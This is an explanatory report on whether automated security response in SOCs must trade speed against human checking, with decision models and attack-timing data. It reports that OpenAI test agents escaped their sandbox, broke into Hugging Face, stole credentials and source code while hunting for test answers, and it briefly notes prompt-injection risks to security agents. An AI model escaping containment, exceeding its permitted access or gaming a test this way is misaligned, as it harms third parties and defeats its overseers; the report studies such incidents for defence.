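# Speed and human verification in automated security response: whether one must cost the other

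## Automated security response and the people who check it

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Computers, networks and online services log their activity, and detection tools search the logs and raise an alert when something may be an attack. Staff then decide which alerts deserve a response. According to *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025), junior analysts usually sort the alerts, more experienced analysts investigate those the juniors pass on to them, and the most senior handle major incidents and look for intruders on their own initiative.

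Software has long done part of the work of security response, and it now makes some of the decisions too. Programs isolate machines, lock accounts and close alerts, and in some organisations they do so without waiting for a person. What a person can still verify depends on when the software acts during an incident.

### One incident, from log entry to recovery

Suppose an attacker tricks an employee into typing her password into a fake login page. Late one evening, the attacker uses the password to log in to the company network and opens a file server that holds contracts and customer records.

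The login leaves a log entry with an account name, a time, a network address and a record that it succeeded. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) call any observable occurrence an "event" in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They reserve "incident" for an occurrence that endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or a security policy. The password was correct, so nothing in the log entry shows whether the login was also an incident.

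Software alone produces the alert. A detection rule might flag that the account has never logged in from that country, or that it opened four hundred files in ten minutes. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to monitor login attempts for misuse of credentials and to use software to filter events to a number people can review. At this stage, people only write the rules and tune them to miss few attacks without raising too many false alarms.

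The next step is triage, in which the team decides which alerts to investigate and which to dismiss. A junior analyst checks who the employee is, whether she is travelling, and whether the network address appeared in earlier attacks. Software can attach that context to the alert, merge duplicates into one case and close alerts that match a known harmless pattern. The volume of alerts puts teams under heavy pressure to let it do so. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which SOC teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them.

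If the alert survives triage, an analyst investigates which machine the login came from, which files it touched, and whether the same address tried other accounts. Much of this work is gathering information. Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the company Dariel, told the trade site IT-Online that this can take an analyst most of an hour before they make a judgement, though that is one practitioner's estimate. The investigation ends with a verdict on whether the alert is malicious or benign.

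If the verdict is malicious, the team moves to containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading. In this case, they lock the employee's account and cut the attacker's machine off from the network. An analyst can do both by hand, and software can do both within seconds. Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some containment actions, such as quarantining malicious software or moving a compromised machine to an isolated network, but recommend that staff also be able to choose containment actions themselves. Some teams deliberately delay containment and steer the intruder into a decoy environment to gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that this delay can be dangerous because the attacker may use it to compromise other systems.

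During recovery, staff issue a new password, look for altered files and hidden ways back in, and restore damaged data from backups. Software can scan and copy, but Nelson and colleagues want a person to verify the backups before they are used and to confirm with each system's owners that it works again. If the employee had logged in herself, from a hotel on a business trip, recovery means giving her account back, which requires someone to notice that it was taken away by mistake.

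### From blocking rules to agents that choose

The oldest automatic responses are blocking rules. A firewall drops traffic that matches a condition an engineer wrote down, and nobody approves each dropped packet. Playbooks, which came later, are written or programmed sequences of response steps, each for one kind of incident. Mohsin and colleagues describe platforms that run playbooks automatically, blocking an address, isolating a machine or revoking access when certain conditions hold. For the stolen password, a playbook might lock any account that logs in from a new country and then opens more than a hundred files. Mohsin and colleagues note that rigid predefined rules often fail on attack patterns nobody foresaw.

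AI agents, programs built around a large language model that can call other tools, take over the reading and the choosing. Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, built a simple version. It starts with a summary of the network log and an alert that reads only "Suspicious behaviour". In the first call, the model writes a plan with up to four searches from a prepared list, optionally one database query that it writes itself, and keywords for searching text logs. Ordinary code then runs the plan under fixed limits, so that a query can read the data but never alter it. Another call to the model summarises the findings, and a last one either gives a verdict (malicious, benign or uncertain) or sends the case back for one more round.

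The experiment ended at the verdict, but commercial agents can also act on it, and then a model chooses the response. A reviewer can read the conditions in a blocking rule or a playbook beforehand and work out what the software will do with any given alert. Even a bad rule gives the same result every time. A model makes its choice only when the alert arrives, and may not make the same one again from the same evidence. Eilertsen and colleagues ran each of four models 100 times on the same attack logs from a research dataset. One of them, Qwen3 30B, called the attack malicious 95 times, benign three times and uncertain twice, so a manager's approval of an agent's instructions does not amount to approval of its verdicts.

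Unlike a playbook, which tests a few fields of a log entry, an agent reads emails, tickets and web pages, some of which the attacker may have written. Slankamenac warns that attackers can plant instructions in such text to push an agent towards a particular action.

### What, who and when

"Human verification" can refer to very different arrangements, and three questions separate them: what someone checks, who does the checking, and when.

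A person can check the evidence (did this account open four hundred files?), the verdict (do those files point to theft, or to an employee preparing for an audit?), the action (is locking the account the right response?) or the rule (should software lock accounts under these conditions at all?). Passing one of these checks does not mean passing the others. The verdict may be correct, for example, but taking the file server off the network in response shuts out everyone in the company along with the attacker. A security manager may also carefully approve a rule once and never see the cases to which the software applies it.

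A person or a program can do the checking. In a human check, a person examines the evidence for a verdict or action and has the power to change it. A software check tests a proposed action using fixed rules, simulation or statistics, for example by refusing to lock more than five accounts in an hour. Either kind of check adds most when it fails on different cases from the system or person it checks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives a formula for this that was written for software flaws but also applies to verdicts. The share of errors that both parties miss equals the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance between them, which grows when both find the same cases hard. If a model and its checker each fail on 10% of cases, 1% of cases get past both when their failures are independent. If they fail on exactly the same cases, 10% get past both and the check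 catches nothing. Ghanem adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

When a person checks the action matters most for speed. Under prior approval, which the literature often calls "human in the loop", the system proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. Under supervision with veto, or "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or undo the action. In an audit, a person reviews finished cases, usually a sample. If the analyst on duty is away, an attacker can keep using an employee's account under prior approval, whereas under supervision with veto the account stays locked until someone objects, whether or not the lock was justified. Microsoft documents a form of supervision with veto in which software isolates a device for a limited time and operators can release it. An audit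 comes too late to help an employee who was wrongly locked out, but it may lead to a corrected rule before anyone else is affected.

Systems can mix approval before execution with review after it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, lists both, along with a conditional form in which the agent runs alone until a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then stops to ask a person. The terminology is also unsettled. Mohsin and colleagues describe human-in-the-loop roles across a five-level scale from manual work to full autonomy, so the phrase alone does not establish that anyone approves anything in advance.

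*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that where approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy than its configuration or the company's policy indicates. It proposes using figures such as how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal as evidence that the check works. It also describes testing reviewers directly by inserting proposals that contain a material error, blocking them from taking effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

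### Two kinds of error, and why most alerts are false

A response can go wrong in two ways. Wrongful containment means containing a legitimate user, machine or service, like the employee in her hotel. Wrongful dismissal means closing an alert that showed a real attack. A locked-out employee calls the help desk within minutes, but the team may learn of a dismissed attack only from the damage.

Both errors were rare in the experiment by Eilertsen and colleagues. Across the four models, 7 of 400 runs on the attack logs ended in a benign verdict, and 2 of 400 runs on harmless logs ended in a malicious one. However, the verdict was "uncertain" in 172 of the 400 harmless runs, including all 100 by GPT-5-mini, which would leave an analyst to check every one of that model's cases. The experiment used small models, one attack scenario and an invented alert, so its rates are weak evidence of performance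 in a working SOC. The results still illustrate that a system can avoid both errors by handing cases to people, but that it then saves them less time.

Real attacks are also rare among the events that a detector examines, and this makes even an accurate detector wrong most of the time it raises an alert. Take 10,000 events of which 10 belong to attacks. The detector catches all 10 and wrongly flags only 1% of the benign events. (The numbers are invented.)

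| | Attack | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 10 | about 100 | about 110 |
| No alert | 0 | about 9,890 | about 9,890 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Of roughly 110 alerts, 10 are real, so the chance that any one alert shows an attack is about 9%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result: the share of events that are attacks (0.001), times the chance that an attack triggers an alert (1), divided by the share of all events that trigger one (0.01099), is about 0.09. People tend to guess about 99% because they overlook how many events are benign, an error that psychologists and statisticians call the base-rate fallacy.

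Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the argument to computer security. He imagined a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. If a detector caught every trace and raised false alarms on one benign record in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson believed that if few alarms were real, staff would quickly learn to ignore them all, even if they had time to investigate each one. Tuning does not fully solve the problem, because a detector set to catch more attacks also flags more harmless activity.

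Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calculated how many analysts would be needed to check the alerts. For a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, a tool that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, and analysts who each clear 12 alerts an hour, he arrived at about 37,000 analysts per shift. The figure is extreme because he counts every packet as a separate event, and he concedes that the problem is milder for tools that examine whole connections.

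In the invented example, software that contained the user or machine behind every alert would stop 10 attacks but also cut off about 100 legitimate users or machines. An analyst who closed every alert unread would be right about 91% of the time but miss every attack. Someone or something has to separate the attacks from the false alarms, and at Erbacher's rate of 12 alerts an hour, that would take one analyst a little over nine hours.

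## The argument that faster response means less human checking

At twelve alerts an hour, an analyst may reach the stolen-password alert only after the attacker has copied every contract on the file server. Even if she opens that alert first, she needs some minutes to examine it, and the copying continues while she does. Many people in the security industry conclude that a response can be fast or checked by a person, but not both. The argument has four premises:

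1. Some attacks do serious harm sooner than a person can check a response to them.
2. A useful human check has a minimum duration, however good the analyst's tools are.
3. A human check is worth having only before the action.
4. A person must make the check on each case.

The conclusion is that, for those attacks, a response fast enough to prevent the harm is an unchecked one.

### What follows from the premises

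The argument's conclusion follows from its premises. The "time left" is the time between the detection of an attack and the harm that the response should prevent. Suppose the time left is four minutes and a useful check takes at least five. The analyst has to examine this particular case, so she cannot start before the alert arrives, and she has to finish before anyone acts. Containment would then come at least a minute too late. To contain the attack in time, the team has to skip the check.

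Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject a premise. If better tools could shorten a check without limit, the analyst could fit it into four minutes. If a check were still useful after the action, software could lock the account at once and the analyst could release it later. If nobody had to examine each case, a manager could approve a locking rule in advance, or a program could test each lock. Measurements of attacks would show whether any leave so little time.

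Because the argument starts from "some attacks", it supports only the weak claim that faster response means less human checking for some attacks and some actions. The strong claim, that it always means less checking, is false. If an intruder needs two days to find the file server, a team that cuts its response from five hours to one can still examine the case as thoroughly as before. Speed and checking compete only when the time left is shorter than the check plus everything else the team has to do. The action also matters, since it is much easier to insist on a check before wiping a machine than before locking an account for ten minutes.

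Ghanem accepts the argument's premise about time but rejects the requirement that a person check each case. When software patches a flaw in seconds, he writes, a human approval step is "not a safeguard but a bottleneck", and he expects organisations to remove it. He measures time pressure by dividing the time available for a decision by the time a competent person needs to review it, which gives 0.8 in the example above. He argues that when this ratio is below one, people can no longer approve each action. The organisation can either let software act within limits set by an accountable person or leave that action unautomated.

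### Who argues for each side

Several of the people who want AI to act without approval sell products for that purpose. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO* quotes George Kurtz, whose company sells AI software for triage, as saying in his keynote of 1 September 2026, "When attacker has inference speed, there is no breakout time." Inference speed is how fast an AI model turns an input into an output, and breakout time is how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine to others. Taken literally, the remark would leave no time for software to respond either, so it makes more sense as a claim that people are too slow. Craig Opie, co-founder of Holocron Security, calls response with a human in the loop "a very slow process" in a press release, EIN Presswire's *Machine-Speed Cyber Warfare Forces Shift Beyond Human-in-the-Loop Security Models* (2026). The chief executive of the security company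 Mitiga writes in TechRadar's *Security at machine speed* that attackers can settle the outcome before many organisations can respond. However, the chief executive blames slow purchasing and governance approvals as well as slow analysts, and removing a check from the SOC would not speed up purchasing or those approvals.

Mike Baker, head of security at DXC Technology, speaks as a buyer, although DXC also sells IT services. In TechTarget's *How DXC Technology uses agentic AI in the SOC*, he says only "physically impossible rates of defense" can counter attacks that arrive at physically impossible rates. DXC has put AI agents on all its security monitoring tools. Baker still wants people involved and says the junior analysts whose work the agents took over can retrain as humans in the loop.

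On the other side, Huntress, which staffs a SOC around the clock for its customers, argues in *Incident Response Automation* that ambiguous or risky containment needs an analyst who understands the business. The company says its SOC takes about eight minutes on average to send a report or close an alert, which would mean that a human check can be quick. But this figure does not measure how soon anyone contains an attack.

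Stellar Cyber sells AI triage but keeps a human review step. In customer trials, the software's verdicts matched people's 99.7% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026). Lisa Liu, a marketing manager at the company, defended the review by saying that one missed call "could compound into a disastrous incident".

Arctic Wolf, another security company, has promoted both automated response and human review. In April 2026 it described a security operations centre in which AI agents carry out most detection, investigation and response, while a "judge" passes doubtful cases to people, as ITWeb reported in *Agentic SOC*. By October, in ITWeb's *The trillion-dollar AI bet needs a security strategy*, it was emphasising human review. Its main example came from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent tried to slip malicious code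 into an open-source project and a human maintainer refused it. This is good evidence that human review can stop an attack, but it does not bear on the argument about speed, because a maintainer can take as long as he likes to review a contribution and the code does no harm until he accepts it.

Some contributors want to divide the work between people and automation by type of action. Tushar Badlani and Mohit Bansal run security work at Figma and Webflow, which make design and website software, so they have less of a commercial stake than most. In *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One*, Badlani and Bansal (2026) would take people out of the response where speed decides the outcome and keep them for actions that are hard to undo. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy* describes the time teams spend on validation and escalation as a weakness, but would allow autonomous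 action only in a narrow scope, with quick rollback and reasons that staff can follow. Ferguson (2026), in a separate article also called *Assume Autonomy*, urges security leaders to rethink authority and oversight before decisions outpace human control. Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, is more worried about AI agents dismissing alerts, and asks for stronger evidence before they close them.

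Despite their slogans, the camps agree on some points. Huntress describes playbooks that isolate a machine without approval when the threat is obvious, and nobody quoted here wants software to take every action alone. They disagree mainly about containment that could interrupt the business. For example, Badlani and Bansal would have a person decide whether to isolate a production server, while Ghanem would let software do so if the team has tested how to reverse the isolation.

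Buyers are cautious about automation, at least in the related field of repairing software flaws. Kai (2026), which sells automatic repair, surveyed 500 heads of security. Lack of trust in automated decisions was the biggest barrier to more automation for 52%, though 32% already allowed some automatic repairs. But because 60% said they took more than a week to fix critical flaws, their answers are weak evidence of what they would allow with only four minutes to act.

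### Where the time goes

Response time has five parts. Software detects the attack, the alert waits in a queue, an analyst or a program gathers evidence, one of them decides, and a tool carries out the action. Removing a human check saves only the time the alert waits for a person and the time that person spends deciding.

Here are four ways to handle the stolen password, with invented times in minutes. The times exclude detection because the time left is counted from when the software detects the attack.

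| | All by hand | Software gathers evidence | Same, with an analyst on call | No human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 20 | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| Evidence gathering | 30 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Execution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 56 | 28 | 10 | 3 |

Cutting the response time from 56 minutes to 10 doesn't reduce checking, since the analyst spends five minutes on the decision in both cases. Removing her saves another seven minutes. The team can keep the check if the attack leaves 15 minutes to respond, but not if it leaves four. A manager who compared only the first and last columns would attribute the whole 53-minute saving to removing the check, although most of it came from faster searches and a shorter queue.

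Badlani and Bansal call the gap between an alert and an authorised action "decision latency", but by their own account most of it isn't spent deciding. They list triage, collecting context, judging severity, escalation and approval, and cite a report from Microsoft and Omdia that teams use 10.9 consoles on average. Software that put the evidence on one screen would shorten several of these steps without changing the approval. But the analyst would then depend on the program's selection and might not notice that it had failed to fetch a log. Huntress says, without giving figures, that response slows down most at the hand-off to a person, and that the delay depends on how soon an analyst picks up the case and whether she has enough information to act.

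Automated systems also have slow parts. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent system for security operations centers (SOCs) and breaks down the delay in one complete response. The system decided in under 100 milliseconds and spent most of the remaining time writing text. If that text is an explanation for staff, the system could contain the attack first and write the explanation afterwards. The design still reserves irreversible network changes for a person.

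Average response times can hide the delay in cases that people check. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), a paper on AI agents in finance, offers an illustrative model in which every case takes the automated processing time and only escalated cases also wait for a person. In a hypothetical example, processing takes two minutes, a person adds 30, and the system escalates one case in ten. The average is five minutes, but nine in ten cases take two minutes and the rest take 32. If the system escalates the cases it has difficulty with, a serious attack may well be among the slow ones.

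### Acting now or checking first

Even when a check would cost time, it may be worth the harm done in the meantime. Suppose software proposes to contain a machine. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *H* the harm that a real attack does during the check (including any wait for the analyst), *C* the cost of containing a legitimate machine, and *q* the chance that the check catches such a mistake. Assume for now that the analyst never rejects a correct containment and that her time is free. The losses are then:

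| | Attack is real (chance *p*) | Attack is not real (chance 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0 | *C* |
| Check first | *H* | (1 − *q*)*C* |

On average, acting now loses (1 − *p*)*C*, and checking first loses *pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*C*. Subtracting (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)*C* from both leaves a short rule. Acting now is cheaper when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*qC*.

The left side is the expected harm from waiting, and the right side is the expected harm from the mistakes the check would have prevented.

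If *p* = 0.9, *H* = $5,000 and *q* = 0.8, waiting costs an average of $4,500 and the check saves an average of 0.08*C*. Acting now is therefore cheaper as long as *C*, the cost of a wrongful containment, is less than $56,250. If *C* is $20,000, acting now saves an average of $2,900.

The result depends heavily on *p*. If the attack is real only half the time, waiting costs $2,500 on average and the check saves $8,000, so the team should check first. With these costs, the two options break even when *p* is about 0.76. A team that trusts a model that reports 90% confidence but is right only half the time would lose an average of $5,500 per case by skipping the check. If the team knew only that the detector in the earlier example had raised an alert, *p* would be about 0.09, and acting now would be cheaper only if a wrongful containment cost less than $625.

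*H* is also easy to get wrong, because it covers only the harm done during the check, not all the harm the attacker might eventually do. If harm builds up steadily at $1,000 a minute, a five-minute check that an analyst starts at once gives the $5,000 above. If the alert first sits in a queue for 20 minutes, *H* rises to $25,000, and acting now becomes cheaper even when the attack is real only half the time (checking first costs an expected $12,500, against $8,000 for acting now). The team could then drop the check, or keep it and shorten the queue. Other harm comes all at once, as when an intruder starts encrypting the company's files. *H* is then close to zero if the check ends before that moment and very large if it ends after, and the argument from the four premises concerns only the checks that end too late.

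Analysts also make mistakes in the other direction. Let *r* be the chance that the analyst wrongly rejects the containment of a real attack, and *D* the further harm that the attack then does. Each real attack now costs *H* + *rD* under checking, so acting now is cheaper when

*p*(*H* + *rD*) > (1 − *p*)*qC*.

In the earlier case that favoured checking, the attack had an even chance of being real, a wrongful containment cost $20,000, and there was no queue. If an attack that stays uncontained does another $200,000 of damage, checking remains cheaper only while the analyst wrongly rejects fewer than 5.5% of real attacks. Including the cost of the analyst's time lowers that limit a little. So an organisation that wants to justify a check has to know how often its analysts are wrong, as well as how often the software is.

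Few organisations can put reliable dollar figures on any of this. *Survivor* (2019), a system for containing intrusions on a single computer, rates costs in words such as "low" and "high" because it assumes that accurate asset values and records of past intrusions are unavailable. The simpler rule is somewhat less demanding than dollar figures, since it needs only the ratio of *C* to *H*. A manager who cannot price a wrongful lockout may still be able to say that it is about four times as bad as giving an intruder five more minutes.

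The rule also doesn't cover every error, because it applies only once software has proposed containment. Software that closes alerts by itself can miss attacks before that point. In a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), automatic response was faster than having a person review every alert, but it contained 17 attacks, while human review contained 32.

### Earlier models of the choice

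Researchers have weighed the costs of responding to intrusions for more than two decades. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues wanted detection systems to account for cost as well as accuracy. *Cost Factors and Metrics*, a chapter of an earlier version, separates the damage done by an undetected attack from the cost of acting on an alarm and the cost of running the detector.

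Much of this early work concerned systems that only raised alarms. Mitrokotsa, Dimitrakakis and Douligeris (2008), in *Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification*, took as given that a false alarm costs much less than a missed attack. That is reasonable when a false alarm takes five minutes of an analyst's time, but once an alarm can automatically take a payment server offline, a false one may cost more than many attacks.

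The closest precedent for the act-or-check rule comes from general automation research. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a criterion for whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It combines how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm with how bad each possible outcome would be and the prior probability of a failure. The criterion picks one of the two, whereas in a SOC the person usually checks what the machine has proposed, and the main drawback of checking is delay.

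Some recent models still leave out either the person or the delay. *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (2026) assigns separate values to correct and mistaken containment and to correct and mistaken inaction, but its software can only contain or do nothing; it cannot ask an analyst. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) includes that option, with a fixed penalty for each decision sent to a person and another penalty for errors in decisions made without one. Any harm from waiting would have to be included in the fixed penalty.

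*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also assumes a fixed cost per review, and shows that the best policy may be to review only some actions. If the expected harm of an unreviewed action is constant, the best policy is to review everything when that harm exceeds the cost of a review, and nothing otherwise. But an agent may build on its own earlier mistakes, for example by treating a wrongly cleared account as trustworthy in the next case. Each additional unreviewed action then makes the others more dangerous. In the book's example, where the basic harm is a third of the cost of a review, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

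*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) focuses on the delay. Its defender is a program that counts alerts and login attempts at regular intervals and uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability that an intruder is inside. It can then wait for more evidence or take the next of three steps. The first revokes user certificates, the second blocks suspicious addresses, and the third blocks all traffic from outside, which cuts off every customer. Waiting keeps the service running but gives any intruder more time, so gathering more evidence risks harm, much as it does when a SOC asks an analyst to check.

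Hammar and Stadler prove that, if intrusions tend to produce more alerts, the best policy is to take each defensive step once the probability of an intrusion passes that step's threshold. The thresholds never fall from one step to the next, so the last step, cutting off every customer, requires at least as much certainty as any earlier one. They assume that the attacker follows a fixed script and that the defender takes its steps in a fixed order.

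They then had a program learn the thresholds and tested them on a replica of a company network. The learned policies stopped nearly all intrusions and did much better than a rule that acted on every alert. But two of the three simulated attackers were stealthy enough that the alert counts were similar with and without them. Against those two, the program was more likely to act before any intrusion began.

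## How much time an attack leaves for a check

The argument's first premise is that some attacks do serious harm before a person can check a response to them. Security companies publish figures on how fast attackers move, but the usual measures don't show how much time is left for a check, because they start when the intruder gets in rather than when software detects the attack.

### What the published measures count

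| Measure | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | An intruder gains access to a first machine | The intruder moves onto another machine |
| Hand-off time | One criminal group gains access | A second group has access too |
| Time to data theft | An intruder gains access | Data starts to leave the network |
| Dwell time | An intruder gains access | Someone detects the intrusion |

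An intruder who has just broken out may not have stolen or damaged anything yet, although the team now has two machines to isolate. A hand-off changes who can use the access but doesn't affect the victim's files. Time to data theft comes closest to measuring harm, but it ends when the first file is stolen, and losing one file is much less serious than losing all of them.

Dwell time doesn't measure harm. An intruder might do all the damage on the first day and then stay for months. A dwell time of two weeks also doesn't give the team two weeks to respond, because the team can't check a response to an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

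To get the time left, subtract the time to detection from the time to harm:

time left = (first access to harm) − (first access to detection).

If data theft starts 29 minutes after the intruder gets in and the alert comes at 10 minutes, the team has 19 minutes to check it. If the alert comes at 40 minutes, the theft has already been going on for 11. A published time to harm is therefore the maximum time a team could have for a check, and it has that long only if detection is immediate.

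### How fast criminals and spies move

The best-known figures come from CrowdStrike (2026), which sells security software and threat hunting. It puts the average breakout time for "eCrime" (intrusions by criminals rather than states) at 29 minutes in 2025. CrowdStrike calls this 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes of first access.

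No analyst can examine a case in 27 seconds, and four minutes is too short for the five-minute check in the earlier examples, even without a queue. Both cases support the premise, but each is a single intrusion. The average is harder to interpret because very different sets of breakout times can produce it. Suppose nine intruders out of ten break out after four minutes and the tenth after 254. The mean is 29 minutes, and a five-minute check comes too late nine times out of ten. If all ten break out after exactly 29 minutes, the mean is the same, but the check is never too late if detection is immediate.

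The average also leaves out intruders who never reached a second machine. Defenders have more time to stop slow intruders on the first machine, so the intruders it counts are probably faster than intruders in general.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between one group's first access and the hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The figures come from investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, where Kutscher is a vice president.

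The 22 seconds are the time it takes a second criminal group to get access, and damage can come later. Criminals who specialise in breaking in used to sell their access on underground markets, which took hours. Now they often install the second group's tools during the initial infection, so that group has access almost at once. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) notes that the second group can use these footholds "on their own timeline".

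Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes one such case. A first group infected a machine with a program called FAKEUPDATES, and a second group began working by hand about 70 minutes later. The second group eventually destroyed the victim's backups and deployed ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment. An alert on the infection would have left more than an hour for a check. Help Net Security reports that the hand-off pattern appeared in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022, so the median comes from a small minority of cases.

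The first infection looks minor, but Kutscher advises teams to treat routine malware alerts as high-priority signs of a second intrusion. This would give analysts the longest possible time to act, but it would also give them many more urgent alerts, most of which may lead to nothing.

Spies move much more slowly. Across all of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities. These medians cover only intrusions that someone discovered, so the typical intruder may well stay longer.

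Both companies' samples are unusual. CrowdStrike relies on its own threat hunters and analysts, who track more than 280 named attackers. Mandiant counts the targeted attacks it investigated, and organisations have little reason to hire investigators for an attack their own staff stopped within minutes. Both companies also earn more when customers worry about fast attackers. But Mandiant concludes that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from human and systemic failures rather than from AI, and it attributes the shorter hand-offs to closer cooperation between criminals.

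### An intrusion by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had switched off some of their safeguards. According to its technical report, the agents escaped the isolated test environment through flaws in a server that supplied software packages. They then searched Hugging Face for the answers to the test.

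Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the campaign. Using that reconstruction, Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* counts about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, with the agents inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half of those days. Here are some of the main events, with times in UTC. The last comes from Hatagale and the others from OpenAI.

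| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 04:35 | Agents upload a malicious dataset |
| 04:38 | A Hugging Face server opens it and exposes its own settings and credentials |
| 05:04 | Agents share stolen credentials with one another |
| 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server |
| 20:18 | Agents extract a key to the company's private network |
| Monday 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download source code |
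| 14:14 | Last recorded action |

The first credentials leaked three minutes after the upload, so a person could hardly have checked a response in time to prevent that. But almost 33 hours passed between the first command and the download of the source code. An analyst could have spent an hour on the evidence and still had more than a day to stop the download. Whether there is time for a human check therefore depends on which harm the team is trying to prevent.

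Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attack operated "at machine speed". The agents averaged nearly three actions a minute, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 7,677 actions on 11 July alone. But most actions achieved nothing, and Hatagale counts only 56 that took data out. An attack with a high rate of actions doesn't necessarily do harm quickly.

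Hugging Face uses language models to triage signals from its systems, and its software detected the intrusion by linking several of those signals into evidence of an attack. According to Hatagale, the software then failed to raise the alert's priority and page the staff on call. The agents did much of their work over the weekend, and by Thursday 16 July the company had published its disclosure. Software that could contain machines by itself might have acted sooner, but so might an analyst who had been paged. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

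The company also closed the flaws in its dataset processing, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. *SEC536*, a course page from the security training organisation SANS, says Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure and contained the attack before OpenAI made contact. Staff ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what had happened, and finished in hours what they say would usually take days. They first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the attack commands in the log, so they switched to a model running on their own machines.

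OpenAI had more time than Hugging Face to prevent the intrusion. On 27 June, two weeks before the first credentials leaked, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders investigated and found that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff had ample time to check, but still wrongly advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

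OpenAI's report also includes a rare timeline of what followed an alert. On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 while agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. At 14:43, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Responders had two hours and 40 minutes between the alert and this theft, but took more than twice that long to begin stopping the tests, at 17:37.

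OpenAI has since set a faster schedule for alerts from software that monitors its models' reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On that schedule, the responders on 19 July would have paused the tests by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets, so they could have kept the human check and still prevented the theft.

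These timings may overstate how much time defenders have, because the agents were looking for test answers and had no reason to cause damage quickly. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Criminals could direct similar agents at theft or extortion from the start. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* reports that the security company Sysdig observed a May 2026 attack, apparently led by an AI agent, that went from the first exploit to database theft in under an hour.

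### When the alert comes too late

An attack can go undetected until there is no time left for a check. In 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim first learned of the attack from the attacker, usually when the attacker demanded money. The victim's own staff or tools found the attack first in 41% of cases, and outsiders warned the victim in the other 15%. Removing a human check would have done little for the 44%, because they had no alert for software to act on.

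OpenAI was in a similar position with Hugging Face. The alert that led it to link its agents to the intrusion came on 19 July, six days after the agents' last recorded action there, so nothing OpenAI did in response could have stopped the source code from being taken.

Late detection also makes a check harder, because little evidence may remain even if the analyst has plenty of time to examine it. Mandiant found that intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor into network equipment, lasted 393 days on average before discovery. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by then they can no longer tell how the intruder got in.

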